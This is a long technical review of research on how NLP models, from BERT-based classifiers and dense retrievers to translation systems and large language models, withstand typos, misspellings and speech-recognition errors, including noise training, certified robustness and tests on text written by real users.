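Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, look for an explanation that doesn't depend on the network's design. They propose that the alterations a model can detect most easily harm its performance most, and that training on those alterations helps most. They call this ease of detection "learnability".

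To measure it, they first discard the real labels of a data set and give each text a random label, 0 or 1. They then apply one kind of alteration, such as keyboard typos, to some of the texts labelled 1 and train a model to predict the labels. Since the labels are random, only the alteration can help the model to predict them. In the test, they take new texts labelled 1 and compare the model's accuracy on altered and unaltered copies:

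learnability = accuracy on altered copies − accuracy on unaltered copies

A model that has learned to spot the alteration correctly answers 1 for every altered copy and wrongly answers 0 for every unaltered one, so its learnability is 1. A model that has learned nothing gives both copies the same answer, so its learnability is 0. Every model spotted the alterations well when all the training texts labelled 1 contained them. Differences appeared when few did, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the procedure at eight rates of alteration, from 0.1 to 100 percent. They combined the results into one number, the area under the curve of learnability against the logarithm of the rate.

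They did this for four classifiers, eight kinds of alteration and three data sets. Separately, they measured how much accuracy each classifier lost on altered text after ordinary training, and how much it gained when altered copies were added to the training data. Alterations that were easier to spot tended to lower accuracy more; the rank correlation between learnability and the change in accuracy was between −0.64 and −0.82. Training on those alterations also tended to help more, with a rank correlation between learnability and the gain of 0.75 to 0.85.

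Of the eight alterations to film reviews, replacing letters with digits, as in "rar3", was the easiest to spot, and adding or removing spaces was the hardest on average. Keyboard typos came in the middle, but they were the hardest for RoBERTa to spot and the third easiest for BERT.

The measure predicts that noise training will help most with conspicuous errors and little with those a model barely detects. This is less informative than it seems, because when an error barely lowers accuracy, training has little to recover. Zhang and colleagues argue that room for improvement does not fully explain the results, but they report gains in accuracy rather than the share of lost accuracy recovered, which would have accounted for the size of the loss. They also acknowledge that they have not shown the link between learnability and robustness to be causal.

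The evidence for transfer is only indirect, because each model was tested on the same alteration it was trained on. Two kinds of edit could be equally easy to detect for unrelated reasons, and training on one would then not help with the other. The procedure could be extended by training a model to detect one family of edits, such as swaps, and checking whether it also detects a held-out family, such as keyboard errors. If it did, the two families would have similar effects inside the model, and noise training would be more likely to carry over.

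### Typos that break tokens

Another approach adds noise to the vectors inside the model instead of to the spelling. If a typo changed a sentence's vectors only slightly, training the model to withstand every small change to them would protect it against every kind of typo.

Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, tested this kind of training on pretrained models that they adapted to new tasks with few examples. Their method calculates the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which a change to the token vectors would hurt the model most. It then shifts every entry of those vectors by a tiny fixed amount in that direction and trains the model on the result:

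shift = ε × sign(gradient), with ε = 0.0001

Random nudges have less effect because a random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions is almost always nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so the nudge hardly changes the loss.

In a two-dimensional plot of sentence vectors, most sentences with whole-word changes stayed within the region around the clean sentence that such training is meant to cover, but many with character edits fell outside it. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to tokenization. A typo in "reactivate" turned one token into three ("react", "via" and "te"), and deleting a letter from "card" turned one token into two ("c" and "rd").

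They then tested the methods on a task that asks how two words are related in meaning. The model was DeBERTa-v3, which reads subword tokens, adapted on 1,000 clean examples. Accuracy in percent was:

| Training | Clean | Deleted letter | Swapped letters | Doubled letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 68.5 |
| Random noise on vectors | 89.1 | 61.2 | 57.2 | 69.4 |
| Gradient-chosen noise on vectors | 89.8 | 60.8 | 57.2 | 68.7 |
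| Gradient-chosen noise on vectors and letters | 89.6 | 65.1 | 62.8 | 72.5 |

Gradient-chosen noise on the vectors recovered about 1 percent of the accuracy lost to each kind of typo. The method in the last row also trained on real character edits. For each sentence, it picked one of seven kinds of edit at random, generated every version with a single edit of that kind, and used the gradient to choose the one likely to hurt the model most. This recovered 15 to 19 percent of the lost accuracy. But the seven kinds included deletions, swaps and doubled letters, so the result doesn't show that the protection transfers to kinds of typo left out of training.

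The accuracy figures are stronger evidence than the plot. Reducing vectors with hundreds of entries to two dimensions distorts the distances between them. Another analysis by Cohen and colleagues also found that all kinds of noise, including character edits, shifted sentence vectors by similar small amounts, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that character edits land far away.

Different families of typos all replace familiar tokens with unfamiliar fragments. If this is the main problem for subword models, training on any one family might teach a model to work out words from fragments. Eger and Benz's results support this only in part. Training on keyboard typos helped RoBERTa with natural errors far more in inference than in tagging, although the typos broke tokens in both tasks.

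### Guarantees for every edit up to a limit

With all these approaches, an untested misspelling could still change the model's answer. A certificate is a proof that this cannot happen for a given text if the number of edits stays within a stated limit, whether or not the model was trained on that kind of edit.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, produced such proofs for classifiers that apply letter filters to a whole text. Levenshtein distance is another name for edit distance. They calculate a number G, the most that one insertion, deletion or substitution can change the gap between the scores of two classes. The guaranteed distance is then

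k = ⌊(score of the chosen class − score of the runner-up) ÷ G⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. (With more than two classes, they take the smallest such distance over all the rivals.) If the gap is 2.5 and one edit can change it by at most 1, no two edits can reverse the decision.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues find G by following the effect of an edit through the network. An insertion or deletion adds or removes one letter's vector, and a substitution exchanges one vector for another, so the initial change is limited by the longest vector or the greatest distance between two vectors. The sizes of the filters and of the final weights limit how much each later layer can magnify that change, and G is the product of these limits. During training, which uses no misspelled text, they divide each layer's output by its own limit to keep G at 1 or below.

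They also checked every possible single edit by brute force, which shows how many answers really withstand one edit. For each data set, the table gives the version of the classifier with the most guarantees at distance 1, in percent of texts:

| Task | Correct on clean text | Correct after any single edit (brute force) | Guaranteed at distance 1 | Guaranteed at distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 |
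| Sentences from film reviews | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
| Full film reviews | 74.6 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 5.9 |
| Fake news (50 articles) | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 75.3 |

The classifiers are more robust than the guarantees indicate, since many texts that withstand every possible single edit get no guarantee. In a larger test on 1,000 fake-news articles, 24 percent had a guarantee at distance 5 and 4 percent at distance 10. Longer texts were easier to certify, probably because each letter matters less.

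Limiting G lowers accuracy on clean text. On sentences from film reviews, similar networks without the limit reached 86 to 89 percent in validation but had no certified answers. With the limit they reached 63 to 67 percent, compared with about 56 percent for giving the same answer every time.

The guarantees cover far more edits than earlier guarantees against typos. A sentence in the film-review set has up to 33,742 versions within one edit. An earlier certificate that only allowed replacing a character with one on a neighbouring key had to cover at most 206 versions.

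The proof doesn't extend to transformers or to models with subword tokenizers. For those, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (*AdaptDel*, 2025) classify thousands of copies of the input, each with random tokens deleted, and choose the most common label. If that label leads by a large enough margin, they can prove, with a small chance of error, that a few edits to the original text would not change it.

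Although the method only deletes tokens, its guarantee also covers insertions and substitutions. Two texts that differ by a few edits can become the same thinned copy when the differing tokens are deleted, so the votes for the two texts overlap. Likewise, deleting the "h" from "erfahren" or the "k" from the misspelling "erfakren" gives "erfaren". This might be one reason why training on deletions helps with other edits. The parallel is incomplete, because the proof relies on random deletions when the model is in use, regardless of how it was trained, whereas a noise-trained model receives "erfakren" unchanged.

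The older version of this method in *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes the same share of tokens from every text. Huang and colleagues delete more from longer texts, which raised the average guaranteed distance by more than 50 percent. For the typical text, the number of covered variants grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Only four or five more edits would account for that whole increase, because a single substitution in a text of 200 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about ten million possible outcomes.

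These guarantees cover a limited number of token changes, and one typo can cause several. Misspelling "reactivate" as "reactviate" replaces one token with "react", "via" and "te", which counts as one substitution and two insertions.

A limit counted in letters also covers fewer misspellings than it may seem to, because it applies to the whole text. The news items that Abad Rocamora and colleagues used average roughly 240 characters, or about 40 words. If one word in ten is misspelled, a guarantee for such an item must cover at least four edits. At the highest error rate in Karpukhin and colleagues' German test, the item would contain about 16 misspellings. A limit of one or two edits would cover most short texts only if they were as carefully written as those in Pollock and Zamora's databases.

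Even a single misspelled word can exceed the limit. Swapping two neighbouring letters counts as two edits. "Temer" for "Thema" (topic), one of the German errors that Belinkov and Bisk list, takes three, and "nacherly" for "naturally" takes five.

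## Tests on text that users wrote

Training on random edits worked well against inserted errors for Karpukhin and colleagues, but it made almost no difference when they tested their models on Reddit posts as people had typed them. It raised the BLEU score from 23.6 to 24.1 for French-to-English translation and lowered it from 21.1 to 20.6 for English-to-French.

### Why Reddit posts showed no benefit

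Misspelling seems to be a small part of what makes these posts hard to translate. Michel and Neubig, who collected the posts, ran a spelling checker over them and did not find an especially high rate of errors. The posts differ from edited text mainly in vocabulary, grammar and style. Many of the unusual spellings are deliberate abbreviations. A French writer who shortens "catholique" to "catho" drops five letters, while the training noise changed one letter per word.

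The result is therefore weak evidence against transfer. When inserted errors affected about 3 percent of words or fewer, the same training never added much more than one BLEU point. If the Reddit posts contain typos at about that rate, we would expect a change of roughly half a point even if the protection carried over fully. The posts also have no corrected versions, so nobody knows how much the misspellings lowered the score. Karpukhin and colleagues call the finding preliminary because they tried few ways of adding noise.

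### Czech sentences with corrected copies

Náplava and colleagues assembled a test set that avoids both problems. It contains 2,223 Czech sentences that people typed into the translation website reverso.net. Each comes with a hand-corrected version and a human translation into English, so comparing a model's scores on the original and corrected versions shows how much the errors lower its translation score.

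Their training noise was more elaborate than random edits. They counted the errors in collections of corrected Czech writing by four groups: school pupils, people in web discussions, adult and other learners of Czech, and Romani children and teenagers. A program then reproduced eight kinds of error at each group's rates. It removed accents, changed capitals, misspelled words, replaced prefixes and suffixes, altered punctuation, added or removed spaces, reordered words and swapped common phrases. The misspellings included the four usual character edits and real-word errors such as "brake" for "break". They trained the translation model on a mixture of clean and noisy sentences.

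| System | BLEU on sentences as typed | BLEU on corrected sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training | 43.3 | 50.9 |
| Noise training | 47.0 | 50.5 |
| Clean training, with automatic correction of the input | 44.1 | 50.4 |

The errors lowered the clean-trained model's score by 7.6 points, and noise training recovered 3.7 of those points, or 49 percent. Noise training lowered the score on corrected sentences by only 0.4 points. Running the sentences through a program that corrects grammar and spelling recovered 11 percent of the loss.

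This is good evidence that noise training helps with text from real users. It is weaker evidence for transfer between kinds of error, because the noise imitated the kinds of mistake that Czech writers make. The protection carried over from one set of writers to another, but the experiment doesn't show whether plain random edits would have done as well. Karpukhin and colleagues' random edits recovered 21 percent of the loss from inserted Czech errors, but the two results are only roughly comparable, because Náplava and colleagues had far more training text and their test included missing accents and wrong punctuation, which are easy to imitate.

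### Does the amount of noise matter more than the kind?

Náplava and colleagues conclude that the amount of noise matters far more than the mix of error types. This appears to contradict Heigold and colleagues, who found that a mismatch in the type of error could hurt more than a mismatch in its frequency.

The two claims concern different models. Náplava and colleagues based theirs on models trained on clean text, which they tested with up to 30 percent of words and punctuation marks altered. Scores fell roughly in a straight line, and at much the same rate whichever group of writers the errors imitated. We would not expect a model that has never trained on errors to handle one group's mistakes better than another's. Heigold and colleagues tested models that had trained on one family of edits. Those models had learned to handle particular changes, so their scores depended heavily on whether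 the test contained them.

The groups of writers also made the same eight kinds of error in different proportions, which is a milder contrast than text with only swaps against text with only substitutions. When Náplava and colleagues tested a single kind of error, the kind did affect the results, even for models trained on clean text. Removing every accent from informal Czech lowered the score by about 10 BLEU points. Lowercasing English text nearly halved the score for finding names, but lowercasing German lowered it by only about nine points, because German also capitalizes ordinary nouns and a capital letter is weaker evidence that a word is a name.

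The two studies differ slightly on how much noise to use in training. Heigold and colleagues' German taggers did about equally well at every level of training noise. Náplava and colleagues trained a Czech grammatical analyser at a range of noise levels, and it did best when the training level was close to the test level. Error rates vary widely between users. In the Czech collections, errors affected 6 percent of words and punctuation marks in pupils' essays, 16 percent in web discussions and 22 percent in learners' essays.

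Noise training makes models perform worse when users make few mistakes. In translation, grammatical analysis and name finding, models trained on clean text did best on clean text, but models protected by noise training or automatic correction overtook them before about 5 percent of words were altered. Noise training beat correction for translation, which had a large training set, while correction worked better for the other two tasks, which had less training data.

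### Misspelled search queries

A search query has only a few words, so one typo can spoil it. Many search systems now use a dense retriever, a model that turns the query and every passage into vectors and returns the passages whose vectors best match the query's. Zhuang and Zuccon (2022), in *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*, examined how typos affect a dense retriever built on BERT, which reads subword tokens. Their test queries had only seven tokens on average, and in about three quarters of them a single random typo changed two or three. Retrieval suffered more when a typo changed more tokens, which supports the view that broken tokens are a large part of the problem for subword models.

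Zhuang and Zuccon also built a small test set, DL-Typo, from 60 misspelled queries that people had sent to the AOL search engine, each with a corrected version. For training, a program makes one random typo in a query and leaves the passage that answers it unchanged. The typo can be an insertion, a deletion, a substitution, a swap of neighbouring letters or an adjacent-key error.

The usual score on DL-Typo is nDCG@10, which rewards a system for putting the best passages near the top of its first ten results. Human judges grade passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfect). In its standard form, the score divides each passage's grade by a discount that grows with its position, and adds up the results:

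DCG = Σ gradeᵢ ÷ log₂(i + 1), for positions i = 1 to 10

Dividing this sum by the highest sum any ordering could reach gives nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1. For example, if the only relevant passage has a grade of 3 and the system ranks it third, the sum is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. The best possible sum is 3, so nDCG is 0.5.

For larger sets of queries with synthetic typos, researchers mostly use MRR@10. Each query scores 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, or 0 if the first ten results contain none, and MRR@10 is the average over all queries. The system in the example would score one third.

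In *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023) retrained the main methods under the same conditions and tested them on both kinds of typo. CharacterBERT is a version of BERT that builds each word's vector with a character CNN instead of looking up subword tokens.

| Retriever | Training | Real typos (nDCG@10) | Share recovered | Synthetic typos (MRR@10) | Share recovered |
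|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Clean queries | 0.276 | – | 0.143 | – |
| BERT | Random typos added | 0.398 | 30% | 0.227 | 45% |
| BERT | Dual self-teaching | 0.432 | 38% | 0.260 | 62% |
| CharacterBERT | Clean queries | 0.268 | – | 0.162 | – |
| CharacterBERT | Random typos added | 0.414 | 39% | 0.258 | 60% |
| CharacterBERT | Dual self-teaching | 0.529 | 70% | 0.288 | 79% |

The BERT retriever trained without typos scores 0.682 on DL-Typo when the queries are corrected. Real typos lower that score by 0.406, and adding random typos to training recovers 0.122 of the loss.

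Tasawong and colleagues developed dual self-teaching, which builds on Zhuang and Zuccon's self-teaching. In self-teaching, the model scores the same passages for a correct query and for a misspelled version of it, and training pulls the misspelled query's scores towards the correct query's. The dual version also compares the scores that correct and misspelled queries get for each passage, and trains the model to tell a passage's own query from other queries. It uses up to 40 misspelled versions of each query, but most of the benefit came with just one. On synthetic typos, BERT scored 0.251 with one version per query and 0.260 with 40.

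In every row, training recovers a smaller share of the loss from real typos than from synthetic ones. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two columns use different queries and scores. Tasawong and colleagues also report the average reciprocal rank for DL-Typo. By that measure, training on random typos recovers only 22 percent of BERT's loss, while dual self-teaching recovers 80 percent of CharacterBERT's, about the same share as on synthetic typos.

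### What 60 queries can show

With only 60 queries, a single query going from a score of 0 to 1 raises the average by 0.017, so differences of that size mean little. Zhuang and Zuccon found that self-teaching beat plain training on random typos by 0.433 to 0.408 with BERT, but when Tasawong and colleagues retrained both, self-teaching scored slightly lower, 0.392 to 0.398. Dual self-teaching's lead over the next-best method in nDCG@10 was statistically significant with CharacterBERT but not with BERT. The evidence that noise training itself helps is stronger, because both groups found a benefit with both retrievers.

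The choice of queries also makes DL-Typo a fairly easy test of transfer. Zhuang and Zuccon picked 15 queries with an insertion, 15 with a deletion, 15 with a swap of neighbouring letters and 15 with a substitution, including three adjacent-key errors. The training noise contains all of these types, so the test measures whether a model trained on random edits can handle the ones people make, but not whether it can handle a type of typo missing from its training. Swaps make up a quarter of the queries, though they were the rarest of the four edits in the Czech, German and French error collections. A word spelled by ear with several wrong letters would fit none of the four groups.

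Newer retrievers may score too low because they find good passages that no one has judged. The judges graded only passages that one of seven systems had placed in its top ten, and any other passage counts as irrelevant. For two systems outside that group, Zhuang and Zuccon found that 20 to 30 percent of the top ten passages had no grade.

Progress on this test has been small since 2023. *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning* (Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, 2024) changed dual self-teaching so that a passage's misspelled queries also count as correct matches for it. This raised the BERT retriever's score from 0.412 to 0.426, close to the 0.432 that Tasawong and colleagues had reported for the original method. Studies of retrievers built on large language models have mostly returned to artificial errors. For example, *On the Robustness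 of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), a broad comparison, makes its misspellings with Zhuang and Zuccon's typo program.

### Rare words and spelling checkers

One possible reason for the gap between real and synthetic typos is that people don't misspell words at random. In *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings*, Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2022) used only simulated typos but varied which words contained them. The retriever trained without typos had an MRR@10 of 28.1 on correctly spelled queries, on a scale of 0 to 100.

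| Where the typos fall | Clean training | Noise training | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 15.1 | 22.0 | 53% |
| Any word except very common ones such as "the" | 11.8 | 18.5 | 41% |
| Phrases that also occur in the right passage, mostly names | 10.5 | 16.5 | 34% |

Typos in names and other informative phrases lowered scores the most, and training on typos recovered the smallest share of that loss. Scores also fell steadily as the misspelled word became rarer in the training queries. The model has few chances to learn the misspellings of a rare word. If people mostly misspell long or unfamiliar words, a test that spreads typos evenly across words will overstate how well noise training works for them.

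Spelling checkers show the opposite pattern. Zhuang and Zuccon compared their best retriever with an ordinary BERT retriever that read queries corrected by one of two checkers. Pyspellchecker is a free program that follows simple rules, while Microsoft's checker for Bing search learns from a large record of what people type and click.

| System | Real typos (nDCG@10) | Synthetic typos (MRR@10) |
|---|---|---|
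| BERT, no protection | 0.283 | 0.136 |
| BERT with pyspellchecker | 0.475 | 0.231 |
| CharacterBERT with self-teaching | 0.473 | 0.263 |
| BERT with Microsoft's checker | 0.716 | 0.303 |
| BERT on correct queries | 0.722 | 0.325 |

Microsoft's checker recovered 99 percent of the loss from real typos and 88 percent from synthetic ones. People tend to repeat each other's misspellings, so a system with enough examples has probably encountered most of them, but a random edit may produce a string that nobody has typed. The noise-trained retriever beat the simple checker on synthetic typos but only matched it on real ones.

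A good spell checker is not always available, as the weak result of automatic correction on the Czech sentences shows, and a poor one can do harm. On correctly spelled queries, pyspellchecker lowered BERT's score from 0.325 to 0.276 by changing words that were right. Zhuang, Shou and colleagues (2023), in *Typos-aware Bottlenecked Pre-Training for Robust Dense Retrieval*, trained a model to restore hidden words before training it to search, and report that this narrows the gap with systems that use a separate, complex checker.

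### Questions that people retyped

*NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) uses a larger set than the 60 real search queries. Three people retyped 1,190 English questions about Wikipedia passages. They could see the original question but not their own typing, so they couldn't fix their slips. About half of the questions came out with at least one changed character. Because the correct spelling was in front of them, the typists made few errors from not knowing how to spell a word.

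Ravichander and colleagues also tested two other sources of error, speech recognition and machine translation. People read the questions aloud for a speech recogniser to transcribe, and Google's translation engine turned professional German translations of the questions back into English. For training, the researchers imitated each source of error with a program. Their basic typo program replaced a letter with its neighbour in the same keyboard row in a quarter of the words. For speech errors, a computer voice read the questions to a recogniser, and for translation errors, a program translated them into German and back. The researchers then retrained BERT on about 90,000 clean questions together with noisy ones.

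The scores below are F1 scores, which measure on a scale of 0 to 100 how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

| Training data | Original questions | Retyped | Spoken | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.66 | 81.84 | 67.13 | 79.98 |
| Keyboard typos added | 83.89 | 82.22 | 66.04 | 80.20 |
| Speech errors added | 83.41 | 82.43 | 75.89 | 80.32 |
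| Translation errors added | 83.17 | 81.05 | 68.11 | 80.83 |
| All three added | 80.64 | 78.55 | 74.61 | 80.25 |

Training on keyboard typos recovered 13 percent of the points lost on retyped questions, compared with 43 percent on questions with synthetic keyboard typos. Training on speech errors recovered 21 percent on retyped questions, but the two scores there differ by only 0.21 points, equivalent to fewer than three of the 1,190 questions, so they are better regarded as equal. Training on all three kinds of noise lowered the score on retyped questions by more than three points.

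The typists' errors lowered scores so little that any damage to the model's general ability can cancel the benefit of noise training. Before noise training, BERT scored 2.82 points lower on retyped questions than on the originals. Training on keyboard typos reduced this gap to 1.67 points, and training on speech errors reduced it to 0.98, but the trained models also answered the original questions slightly worse. A standard spelling checker, which doesn't change the model, raised the score on retyped questions by 1.41 points, half of the initial gap.

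Another likely reason for the small gain is that the typo program imitated an uncommon error. Ravichander and colleagues went through 150 questions that people had posted on Yahoo! Answers, leaving out deliberate respellings such as "thanx", and sorted the errors by type:

| Error | Example | Number | Probable typing slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apostrophe | "its" for "it's" | 55 | 0 |
| Space | "alot" for "a lot" | 18 | 4 |
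| Deletion | "schol" for "school" | 18 | 10 |
| Substitution | "warrenty" for "warranty" | 12 | 2 |
| Neighbour swap | "tpye" for "type" | 11 | 9 |
| Insertion | "asnswer" for "answer" | 9 | 5 |
| Adjacent key | "if" for "of" | 1 | 1 |

Only one of the 124 errors was a letter replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard. Apostrophe errors made up 44 percent of the total, and most experiments with synthetic noise leave them out. Ravichander and colleagues judged that only 31 of the errors were probably slips of the finger, so their retyping test covers a minority of these users' errors.

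Training on speech noise recovered half of the loss on spoken questions, but much of what the model learned may have been to do without a question mark, which has little to do with misheard words. Speech recognisers usually leave out punctuation, and BERT relies on it. Adding a question mark to the end of each transcript raised the clean-trained model's score by 6.52 points, while training on speech errors raised it by 8.76. Learning to do without question marks could also have helped with carelessly typed questions, though Ravichander and colleagues don't test this.

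### From typos to misheard words

A misheard word is a harder test for typo training than another typo, because a recogniser usually writes a real word. Sidiropoulos, Vakulenko and Kanoulas (2022), in *On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval*, give the example of a question about "reading football club" that came out as "retting football club". They asked four people, none of them native speakers of English, to read out 700 questions that users had typed into Google. A BERT retriever then searched Wikipedia for the transcribed questions. They compared training on clean questions, on random typos and on speech errors made with a computer voice. The figures are the percentage of questions for which at least one of the top five passages contains the answer:

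| Training data | Questions read by a computer voice | Questions read by people |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 38.88 | 16.64 |
| Random typos added | 46.91 | 24.82 |
| Speech errors added | 55.38 | 29.98 |

Typo training added about eight points in both columns, so some of its benefit extends to errors that didn't come from typing. Training on speech errors added 16.5 points for the computer voice and 13.3 for the human voices, a modest decline of 3.2 points.

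The result looks much worse as a share of the drop in score. The clean-trained retriever scored 66.26 on the full set of written questions from which these 700 came. If that is taken as the clean score, training on speech errors recovered about 60 percent of the drop for the computer voice but only 27 percent for people, and typo training recovered about 29 and 16 percent. The recogniser got roughly 40 percent of the words wrong when people spoke, about twice as many as with the computer voice. Sidiropoulos and colleagues conclude that neither kind of synthetic noise generalises well to real speech.

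Even among computer voices, the protection depended on the accent. A retriever trained on speech-recognition errors from an American voice scored 54.84 on the full set of questions when tested with the same voice, 53.54 with an Australian voice and 46.37 with an Indian one. The recogniser also made more mistakes with the Indian voice, so the drop reflects both harder input and a mismatch between training and test.

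The amount of noisy training data mattered too. Adding 400 questions with speech errors raised the score with the American voice from 41.91 to 44.29, and adding 40,000 raised it to 54.84. A few hundred real examples may therefore help a little, but they are unlikely to replace a large supply of artificial ones.

The two studies disagree about whether typo training helps with speech. It raised the score by eight points for Sidiropoulos and colleagues but lowered it by one point for Ravichander and colleagues. The difference in noise may explain part of this. Sidiropoulos and colleagues used random insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps as well as adjacent keys and common misspellings, while Ravichander and colleagues used mainly adjacent keys. This would fit the pattern in the train-and-test grids, where broad noise carried over better than narrow noise. The tasks also differ. The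 retriever that Sidiropoulos and colleagues tested had to find one passage among millions from a handful of words, whereas Ravichander and colleagues gave BERT the right passage, and it only had to find the answer there.

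## Large language models that were never trained to resist typos

Large language models are pretrained on huge collections of web text, which contain many typos. Misspellings such as "teh" and "recieve" appear there in the same kinds of sentence as "the" and "receive", so pretraining incidentally exposes the models to misspellings, perhaps far more than the noise-training experiments did.

Transfer is hard to study in large language models because outsiders seldom know which misspellings the training text contained. A model that reads "dcotor" correctly may have been trained on that string many times, or may have generalized from other misspellings. Fine-tuning experiments, such as those of Liu and colleagues on code-writing models, control only the noise added during fine-tuning. Researchers can learn more by comparing a model's performance on errors that are common on the web with its performance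 on errors that are probably rare there.

### Translation without noise training

*Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, by Peters and Martins, compares conventional translation models with larger and newer ones. The conventional models, from a collection called OPUS, each translate in one direction between two languages and have between 74 and 235 million parameters. NLLB has 3.3 billion parameters and translates between 202 languages. TowerInstruct-7B is a language model built on Llama 2 and adapted for translation, and GPT-3.5 is a general-purpose model from 2023. GPT-3.5's training is unknown, but none of the other models were trained specifically to be robust.

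Peters and Martins misspelled between 10 and 100 percent of the words in a test set, using one kind of edit at a time. They scored the translations with COMET, a trained model that estimates translation quality, and fitted a straight line to the results:

change in COMET score ≈ slope × share of words misspelled

With a slope of −70, a model loses about 7 points when one word in ten is misspelled and about 70 when every word is. The slopes for English-to-French translation were:

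| Model | Clean score | Neighbour swap | Deletion | Doubled letter | Adjacent key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.74 | −71.02 | −64.33 | −47.42 | −73.35 |
| NLLB | 88.11 | −21.81 | −21.56 | −3.60 | −25.07 |
| TowerInstruct-7B | 88.79 | −18.70 | −18.64 | −2.88 | −27.13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.83 | −4.46 | −7.32 | −1.32 | −8.17 |

The four models scored within about a point of each other on clean text, but OPUS's score dropped far more than the others' on every kind of error. GPT-3.5's robustness varied by language. On Korean text with swaps, its slope was −20.89, only slightly better than NLLB's −22.89.

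Size and the number of languages don't fully explain the differences. A 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB handled swaps about as well as the larger one, while M2M-1.2B, a multilingual translation model of nearly the same size, did almost as badly as OPUS. Differences in training text could be responsible, but Peters and Martins don't determine the cause.

The tokenizer does not explain GPT-3.5's lead either. Keyboard errors raised the average number of tokens per English word from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS and from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 therefore received words in nearly as many fragments as OPUS, but its slope for these errors was only a ninth as steep. A model with enough training can apparently recover many words from their fragments.

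The large language models also did better than conventional ones on social media posts, and models that withstood synthetic errors tended to translate such posts better. Peters and Martins found the same advantage on MultiLexNorm, a dataset for replacing informal spellings with standard ones. Correcting the posts before translation helped less than correcting synthetic errors did, probably because the posts had too few errors to make up for the corrector's own mistakes. A stronger model probably also knows more slang and informal grammar, so its better translations of posts are only weak evidence that it handles typos better. In *RoCS-MT v2 at WMT 2025*, Bawden and Sagot (2025) re-annotated the nonstandard passages in a translation test set of user-written text so that researchers can examine different kinds of nonstandard language separately.

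### One-letter errors from Wikipedia

Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, tested older multilingual models on misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history. They compared successive versions of articles and kept pairs of removed and added words that were one edit apart. Their collection, WikiTypo, covers six languages, with from 3,300 pairs (Hindi) to 15,000 (German) in each.

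The one-edit rule excludes words with several wrong letters and every swap of two adjacent letters, because a swap counts as two edits. It also includes changes that aren't misspellings. One French pair is "veux" and "veut", both correct forms of "to want", where an editor might replace one with the other to fix the grammar.

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned nine models on clean text and tested them on text with and without errors. Averaged over three tasks and all the languages each model supports, scores fell by between 2.27 percentage points (mT5-13B) and 4.27 (BLOOM-7B) when the text had errors. These averages mix real errors from WikiTypo with synthetic ones. WikiTypo has few misspelled names, so the test of finding names in text used keyboard errors generated by a program.

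The other two tasks used the Wikipedia errors. Sorting spoken-style requests by intent, such as asking for music, suffered by less than one point. Natural language inference suffered much more, especially in English, where the program replaced 14 percent of the words:

| Model | Clean accuracy | With Wikipedia errors | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT (0.2 billion parameters) | 82.55 | 71.94 | 10.61 |
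| XLM-R (0.3 billion) | 84.79 | 75.21 | 9.58 |
| mT5-300M | 73.91 | 65.83 | 8.08 |
| BLOOM-7B | 89.52 | 82.46 | 7.06 |
| Falcon-7B | 90.68 | 84.59 | 6.09 |
| mT5-13B | 91.28 | 86.03 | 5.25 |

Larger models' scores generally fell less in this test, but the trend is uneven. Averaged over all three tasks, the smallest mT5's score fell less than those of the three middle sizes, partly because it started lower.

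Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues suggest that mT5 was the most robust family because it was trained on the most text. But if exposure to misspellings were the main reason, we would expect English scores to drop least, since mT5's training text contained far more English than any other language. mT5-13B lost 5.25 points in English inference and only 3.41 in Turkish, with about the same share of words altered. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues attribute the larger English losses to the number and type of words that the program happened to change.

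In an earlier paper, *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings*, Cooper Stickland, Sengupta and colleagues (2022) deliberately added misspellings to pretraining and trained models to represent a sentence and its noisy version in similar ways. This improved existing multilingual models on tests with errors from Wikipedia edits, so deliberate training still helped models that had already been exposed to typos incidentally.

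### A generator that imitates typing

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, created MulTypo, a program that imitates typing errors on the keyboards of 12 languages. For each typo, it picks a word, a position in the word and an edit. A word's chance of selection is proportional to the square root of its length, so a nine-letter word is one and a half times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter word.

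MulTypo never selects the first letter of a word, and it is more likely to select letters nearer the end. In "doctor", it selects the second letter 13 percent of the time and the last letter 27 percent of the time. It then makes an insertion 15.25 percent of the time, and a replacement, deletion or swap 28.25 percent of the time each. It replaces a letter with the one to its left or right in the same keyboard row, and it inserts letters from keys neighbouring the intended one.

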